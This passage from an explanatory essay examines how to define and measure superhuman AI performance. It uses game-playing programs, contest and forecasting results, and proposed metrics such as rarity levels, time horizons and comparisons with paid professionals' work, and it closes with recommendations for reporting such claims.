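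Carlsen's peak may owe something to computers, since top players learn from them. But by 2020, a human working with a chess program did no better than the program alone, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Chess programs have therefore passed the stricter test that Genewein and colleagues considered for superintelligence, at least for a single human partner.

Go is less settled. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace (2020) reasons in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that if the May version could beat Ke Jie more than 11% of the time, the October version would beat him more than half the time. This assumes that skill can be ranked on a single scale, so that a player who usually beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones.

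Go programs don't always fit into a single ranking of players by strength. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional in normal play. Pelrine slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a trick that a computer had found by searching for weaknesses. A professional would probably have noticed the danger. KataGo could therefore beat the world's best players but lose to an amateur they would beat easily.

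AlphaStar had a similar weakness, according to the forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*. A version of it beat Serral, then a top player, in a best-of-five match, but people who used tactics aimed at the AI could beat it reliably. One reply to the post suggests reporting both the highest-ranked person whom a system beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. No one beats a chess program that often. For KataGo in 2023, the highest-ranked person would have been a world champion and the lowest-ranked a strong amateur.

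Whether this weakness disqualifies a system depends on how the system is used. A tournament opponent will look for the weakness and steer every game towards it, but a student who wants a strong practice partner may never come across it.

### How long AI took to reach the top

If 95th-percentile skill is close to the best human's, AI should move from one to the other quickly. AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on several tasks.

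| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | roughly level with the best human, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 20 years |
| Image classification | untrained human | trained human | 3 years |

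The figure for images comes from October 2020 summaries (AI Impacts, 2020) that used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It covers only the progress from untrained to trained human performance, so it isn't comparable with the decades that the board games took. The other rows start from beginners rather than the median player, and some early dates are guesses. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that developers have tested programs for some tasks only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person.

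Chess ratings allow a rough estimate of how long programs took to get through the last few percentiles of human players. The best programs went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. AI Impacts quotes 1500 as the rating of an average player. If players' ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, the 95th percentile is at about 1990. At a steady pace, programs would have taken 11 or 12 years to go from the median to the 95th percentile, and 20 more to reach Kasparov's 2851.

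On these assumptions, programs took nearly twice as long to climb the last five percentiles as the 45 before them. This would happen even at a steady rate of progress, because the last five cover 860 rating points and the previous 45 cover only 490. Programs did not slow down after passing the best human, gaining another 656 points from 2006 to 2020, or 47 a year.

The other tasks lack the intermediate dates needed for a similar test. According to Grace, the highest Go ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so the last stretch to the best human may have been relatively short. The chess result fits the general point about compressed percentiles, but it comes from one game and relies on an assumed spread of ratings.

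### Mathematics contests and forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI systems have reached the top of some human contests within a year or two. In July 2026, Agence France-Presse reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, so the AI systems outscored 99% of the contestants, but the contest can't show whether they are better than those seven. At the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. That one-problem gap doesn't show much either, because the system had no problems left to solve.

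Forecasting has no score that marks perfect skill. One day's weather can't show whether a forecaster was right to give a 70% chance of rain, and questions vary in difficulty. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters are therefore compared with each other on the same questions.

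The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2025, the professionals led the best bots by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026.

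*FutureEval Spring results* describes 173 bots that competed on 297 questions in spring 2026. Professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus compared them with the bots that had finished in the top ten. Both sides were teams, so the tie doesn't show how the best bot compares with the best forecaster. Selection may also have helped the bots, since some of those ten were probably lucky that season.

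Open tournaments show again how much the comparison group matters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th of 551 in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, ahead of 93% of the field. All 36 entrants who beat it were among the 51 who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, so it was also 37th in that group, ahead of only 27%. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Cup, which no AI had won before, so the choice of group no longer affected the result.

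People still dispute whether AI has caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) says that it probably has on the institute's own test, though superforecasters last took part in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It reports that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact whenever the market does, a mistake superforecasters have learned to avoid. Finally, it cites the large leads that Metaculus professionals used to have, but the results from spring and summer 2026 largely undermine that evidence.

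### Whether the human range is narrow or wide

If the whole human range is narrow, it hardly matters whether AI is compared with a percentile or with the best human, because it will pass both at nearly the same time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the range is narrow. On his scale of intelligence, which runs from simple animals to minds far beyond ours, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point. He says they look far apart only because people spend their lives comparing themselves with other people.

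The main evidence for a narrow range of human ability is that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other animals or with other possible minds. A small change in design might therefore take an AI from mediocre to brilliant.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide relative to the space below it. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Shockley's figures for laboratory researchers also show a wide spread. The students and researchers had all chosen their activity and were presumably better at it than most, so the gap across the whole population would be larger. AI Impacts also points to running, where the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, despite having nearly identical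 bodies.

The decades AI took to go from beginner to champion level are another argument that human skill spans a wide range. In quiz shows, AI took only two or three years to go from the level of a lower champion to beyond the best human, with IBM's Watson beating the champion Ken Jennings at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But AI Impacts expects the full distance from a beginner to be at least four times as large.

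Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, gives reasons why general AI might cross faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware made a chess program only 30 to 60 rating points stronger. Grace estimates, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. The steps are as follows:

- The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
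- Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to about two of intelligence.
- If intelligence accounts for about half of the differences in chess skill, that gives roughly one standard deviation of chess skill, or 300 points.

If AI gained as much from extra hardware, it could cross the human range in far fewer doublings than chess programs needed. But Grace calls the correlations problematic, and the calculation extrapolates from normal brains to one twice the usual size, which nobody has observed.

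AI Impacts warns against inferring too much from differences in human ability. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if intelligence were very hard to improve. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. The gap between two people's abilities may therefore be a poor measure of how hard it is to advance AI from the lower level to the higher one.

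Yudkowsky's picture is about how much minds differ in design, while most of the evidence for a wide range is about how much their results differ. Two minds can have nearly the same design and get very different results, just as a runner with a bad knee and an Olympic champion have nearly the same body but very different race times. Years of AI progress are a third measure, and they depend on how much money and effort people spend. Chess programs took 49 years, while forecasting bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to nearly level in about one year. That doesn't show that the range is narrower in forecasting, because far more people and computing power went into AI in 2025 than in 1965.

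In choosing a standard, people's results matter more than the similarity of their brains, because employers pay chemists for what they discover. How quickly AI crosses the human range affects how much warning a threshold gives. A threshold at the 95th percentile would have given about 20 years' warning before AI matched the best human in chess, but it might give only months in a field where AI is improving as fast as it did in forecasting.

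### Measuring AI that has passed everyone

People can't always tell whether a system has passed the best human, or by how much. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans and argues that many tests could not detect such ability.

Someone in 1970 could have planned to measure chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters were better than the programs. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Matches between programs avoid this problem, because a program that beats the previous champion program is an improvement on it, whether or not any human understands how.

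Medicine has no equivalent of a match between programs. Researchers usually test a diagnostic system against doctors' answers. If those answers are right 90% of the time, a system that copies them, mistakes included, scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 90%. CheXNet's test had a version of this problem because it scored readers by their agreement with one another.

Manheim's example is a system that detects a cancer too faint for any doctor to see. The test counts this detection as a false alarm. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, someone could go back and discover that the system was right, but Manheim thinks this is unlikely to happen. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors would refuse to give a drug they believed was harmful, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

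Even a measurable outcome may not show how far ahead of humans a system is. Manheim considers self-driving cars safer than human drivers because they have fewer accidents. But they obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they could drive much faster and still be safer than humans.

His argument is weaker where people can check an answer that they couldn't have found. In mathematics, his own example, AI has now proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove, and a computer can verify the proofs. In some fields without an answer key, researchers can also run experiments that measure outcomes. The persuasion researchers counted how much money people gave to charity, so they did not need an expert to judge the AI's arguments. A hospital could randomly assign patients to an AI's treatment plan or a doctor's and compare how many recover, provided that the AI's plans seemed safe enough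 to try.

The comparison is hardest when the outcome takes decades to appear, happens only once or depends on what people value. A government that follows an AI's advice on a constitution can't see how a human adviser's advice would have turned out. If experts disagree with the AI's advice, they may have spotted a mistake or failed to follow better reasoning, and they can't determine which by comparing the AI with the best human.

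## Measures proposed in place of percentiles

Researchers have proposed several measures that keep some of the information a percentile loses. These measures score a system by how rare its level of performance is among people, how far it leads the best human, how long a task it can complete, or how its work compares with work that clients paid professionals to do. They mostly work well when the tail is thin, but each has a different problem when the tail is heavy.

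### Rarity on a logarithmic scale

If a share *p* of the world's people can succeed at a task, a rarity scale puts the task at level

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *B* is the base of the logarithm. Each extra level makes success *B* times rarer. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 1,000 can do is at level 3.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built ADeLe, a system of 18 scales of roughly this kind for abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They described each level from 0 to "5 and above", and GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. An AI system's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the question demands no higher level of any other ability.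 Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences.

These levels are only loosely linked to real people, because Zhou and colleagues did not calibrate them against human test results. They matched the knowledge levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and noticed that roughly one person in 10^(*L*−1) could answer a question at level *L*. They applied this rule of thumb to the other scales too. By that rule, about one person in 2,000 could answer a question at level 4.3.

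In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero and colleagues tried to estimate what share of the world's population could answer a given question correctly. They gathered questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and the British health study UK Biobank. None of these samples represents the whole world, so they asked language models to extrapolate. On one PISA question, for example, 19% of 15-year-olds could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The prompt described the students, gave the question and the 19%, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for schooling, forgetting and cognitive decline.

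Nobody knows the true worldwide success rates, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. The models had to estimate the success rate of everyone who took a test from the rate of one group, such as women or the students of one country. The average error of the five models was between 3 and 4 percentage points on ICAR and between 12 and 16 on TIMSS.

For comparison, assuming that everyone does as well as the group gives average errors of 0.068 on ICAR and 0.129 on TIMSS. The language models' errors were about a third to a half lower on ICAR. On TIMSS, two of the five models did slightly better than this assumption and three did worse. Estimating results for all of humanity requires a much larger extrapolation than either test did.

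The errors also matter more for rare abilities. With a base of 10, mistaking a success rate of 50% for 53% shifts a question by 0.03 of a level, but mistaking 1% for 4% shifts it by 0.6. At level 5, where one person in 100,000 succeeds, an error of a tenth of a percentage point would shift a question by two levels. Guessing also limits how high a question can be placed. About a quarter of people will get a four-option question right even if none of them understands it, so the formula can't put it above level 0.6 unless the wrong options are tempting.

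Romero and colleagues then estimated how much rarer success becomes with each higher ADeLe level. The rule of thumb implies a factor of 10 for every ability, but their fitted factors range from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning, through 5 for knowledge, to 32 for "volume", the time a competent person needs for the task. Taken literally, going from level 1 to level 5 makes success a million times rarer for volume but only 2.5 times rarer for spatial reasoning. A system at level 4 on both would therefore not be equally exceptional at both. These factors rest on the extrapolated success rates, so they are uncertain too.

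Even if someone solved all these problems and measured *p* exactly, a rarity level would still be a percentile in another form. With a base of 10, the 90th percentile is level 1, the 99th is level 2 and the 99.9th is level 3. But this form does undo the compression at the top. On Codeforces, OpenAI's improvement from o1-ioi to an early o3 barely changed the percentile, but it equals 1.0 rarity levels, compared with 0.37 for the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview. This arguably overcorrects, because the o3 gain was only 13% larger than the o1-preview gain in rating points.

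What a level is worth in performance depends on the tail. Under a power law, the share of people above a score *x* is (*x*/*k*)^−*α*, where *k* is the lowest score. Setting that share equal to *B*^−*L* and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *k* × *B*^(*L*/*α*)

so each level multiplies performance by *B*^(1/*α*). With a base of 10 and an *α* of 2, that is about 3.2. It would be 2.2 if *α* were 3, and 8.4 if it were 1.08, the lower of the two estimates for bestselling novelists.

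A bell curve has no such constant factor. The next table uses the same three example distributions as the earlier table of percentiles and scores.

| Step | Normal: points added | Lognormal: score multiplied by | Power law: score multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Level 4 to 5 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
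| Level 5 to 6 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The scale therefore suits power laws, where each step up in level is the same percentage gain in performance. On a thin tail, it makes small differences at the top look large. For example, a mail carrier's output rises by 16% from level 1 to level 2 but by only 5% from level 5 to level 6.

The scale also can't measure ability beyond that of the best human. A task that only one person in eight billion can do is at level 9.9. If nobody can do a task, *p* is zero and the level is infinite, so a system that barely beats everyone gets the same result as one that is far ahead. Zhou and colleagues set no upper limit on their scales and could describe a level 12, but that number would no longer be defined by a share of the population.

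### A required lead over the best human

A margin definition distinguishes a narrow lead from a huge one. The AI Futures Project's version, quoted above, requires an AI to beat the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. How demanding this is depends heavily on the scale used to measure skill.

Take the power law with an *α* of 2 and a minimum of 1, and suppose that the best human is one in a million. The median person then produces 1.41 units and the best produces 1,000. In raw units, the system must produce

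1,000 + 2 × (1,000 − 1.41) ≈ 2,997

which is about three times as much as the best human. On a logarithmic scale, gaps are ratios. The best human produces 707 times as much as the median, so the system must beat the best human by that ratio twice over, which is 707 × 707, or 500,000 times. A system that produced a thousand times as much as the best human would easily pass in raw units and fail badly on the log scale.

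If the best human produces *r* times as much as the median, the system must produce 3 − 2/*r* times as much as the best human in raw units and *r*² times as much on a log scale. When the tail is thin, the two requirements are fairly close. The best mail carrier in a million delivers about 1.9 times as much as the median one, so the system would have to deliver 1.95 times as much as that person in raw units and 3.6 times as much on a log scale.

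The AI Futures Project instead converts ranks to positions on a bell curve, where the best person in a million is 4.75 standard deviations above the median and the system would have to be 14.3 above. If the power law continued without limit, someone that rare would produce about 7 × 10^19 times as much as the best human. The project presumably means skill, not output, so anyone who applies its definition to theorems or sales has to decide how to convert between the two.

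A heavy tail also makes the best human hard to measure. In a random population of a million, the top performer's output under this power law has a 90% chance of falling between about 580 and 4,400, a nearly eightfold range. The log-scale threshold depends on the cube of the best human's output, so it would range over a factor of about 450. For mail carriers, the corresponding range for the best performer's output is only 1.86 to 2.01 times the median.

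A margin over the best human is most useful when it is stated in a unit people already care about and no fixed multiple is required to count as superhuman. For example, the claim that a system cures three times as many patients as the best doctor doesn't depend on a scale of skill, and readers can decide whether three times is a lot.

### The length of task a system can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. They also ran each AI system about eight times on each task, and then fitted

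chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *β* is how quickly the system's success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizons of leading systems doubled about every seven months.

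A system with a 110-minute horizon fails half of the 110-minute tasks, and its horizon for succeeding 80% of the time is four to six times shorter. It also does not perform like a person who has 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people they had timed, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, and found a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up and move on to another task.

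The horizon also depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's code to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainers already knew the code, so their speed doesn't necessarily mean they were better programmers. The AI systems did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held for every task, a horizon of 110 minutes in contractor time would be between 6 and 22 minutes in maintainer time.

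Differences in speed have a similar effect. Suppose that a system has a two-hour horizon based on typical professionals, and that people's times follow a lognormal distribution, as Kwa and colleagues found they roughly do. Timing people at the 99th percentile of speed instead would shorten the horizon to about 75 minutes if the spread is narrow (a *σ* of 0.2), and to 12 minutes if it is wide (a *σ* of 1). The time horizon therefore depends much more on who is timed when the tail is heavy than when it is thin.

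Even when the same people are timed, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and a later set of 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

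Completion time also does not measure how few people can do a task. A mathematician might need ten minutes for a step that hardly anyone else could ever work out, and METR's method would count it as a ten-minute task. The method averages only successful attempts, so people who never finish do not lengthen the time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, which people often failed.

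The scale can extend past the best individual, since some tasks take a person years, but in practice it is limited by the longest task that someone has been willing to time. METR had no usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian think going beyond the current limit of about 30 hours would be difficult, and METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *BRIDGE* (2026) says that each new benchmark needs its own human study, and proposes predicting the human times from AI results. That would save money, but it would rely on the link between time and difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be uneven.

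### Comparison with paid professionals' work

An employer might prefer to know whether a system's work is as good as the work people are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a slide deck. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

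*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test of 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and video games. The projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The automation rate is not the percentage of freelancers the model outperforms.

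The index can't rank a system among professionals because it has only one person's work for each project. If the projects were split evenly between logo design and architecture, a system could reach 50% by beating every logo designer and losing to every architect, or by being exactly average at both. Ranking the system would require many people to do the same project. At the average price of $633, hiring 20 freelancers for each of the 240 projects would cost about $3 million.

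A win rate also mixes skill with luck, as OpenAI's persuasion scores did, because one piece of work shows only how well someone did that time. The automation rate counts a tie as a success, so even a rate of 100% would not establish superhuman performance. If nearly every freelancer can separate the vocals from a song well enough, a system that does so passes without being better than any of them.

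The graders also disagree. On GDPval, two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and the experts made independent mistakes, each would be right about 82% of the time. A system whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons. Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was 94%, but most of the AI work at that time was plainly unacceptable, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

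A win rate measures how often a system beats professionals but not by how much, so it works better when the skill distribution has a thin tail than when it has a heavy one. A system that usually wins is at least about as useful as any professional if they all produce work of similar value. But when a few professionals produce most of the value, comparing the system with one random professional per task mostly compares it with ordinary ones. A win rate also gives a narrow win on a small job the same weight as a heavy loss on a big one.

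The average project price in the index was more than three times the median of $200, which suggests a heavy tail. The agent that completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 earned 1.2% of the money, or $1,720 of a possible $143,991, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Mazeika and colleagues report both percentages, which is more informative than reporting either alone.

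They also compare AI agents directly with each other and turn the results into Elo ratings, with the freelancers fixed at 1,000. The best agent in October 2025 scored 509. These ratings can keep rising after a system passes the human level, and can separate two systems that both pass every project, but they still depend on evaluators who can tell which work is better.

Both tests leave out much of what professionals do. GDPval gives the system full instructions at the start, while real clients often don't know exactly what they want. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with people. A system could therefore do well on both and still be a poor replacement for the professionals whose work it matched.

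### What a report of a superhuman claim should state

None of these measures works for every task, so a report should give enough information for readers to apply the definition they care about. The STREAM standard already covers the people in a human baseline and the conditions of their test, and Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025. A claim that a system is superhuman needs some further details:

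- the task and the unit of performance, and why that unit matters;
- the definition of "superhuman", including any percentile or margin the system had to pass;
- the date of the human test, and the number of attempts that each side had at each task;
- the system's actual score, along with the median human score and the scores of the best few people;
- whether a percentage is a rank among people, a rate of winning comparisons or a share of tasks completed, and how it treats ties;
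- the margin of error, and which figures come from a fitted curve rather than from people who were tested;
- how the result changes with a stronger comparison group or with equal time and tools.

The scores of the best few people are probably the most useful addition, since they show whether the people who outperform the system are slightly or vastly better than it. Publishing these scores requires no further testing. Publishing every participant's score, without names, would be even better, because other researchers could then check the shape of the tail.

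Anyone reporting results on a scale such as task length or rarity should also explain what a step on that scale means. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking whether the tasks represent real ones, whether the human measurement means the same thing for every task and predicts AI success, and whether equal steps can be read as equal gains. A developer could plot human time against AI difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian did, and publish the plot to show where the scale is uneven.

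A developer could report a comparison with human experts in one paragraph. Suppose it tests a chemistry system on planning how to make 100 molecules. The report might state that the system produced workable plans for 70 of them, with one attempt at each. The median was 40 for 60 industrial chemists who each had at least five years' experience, a week of paid time and the same software. The system outscored 57 of the 60, or 95%, with a margin of error from 86% to 99%. The three chemists ahead of it scored 72, 73 and 76. Readers could see that the system is better than most industrial chemists at this task and close to, but not above, the best of those tested.
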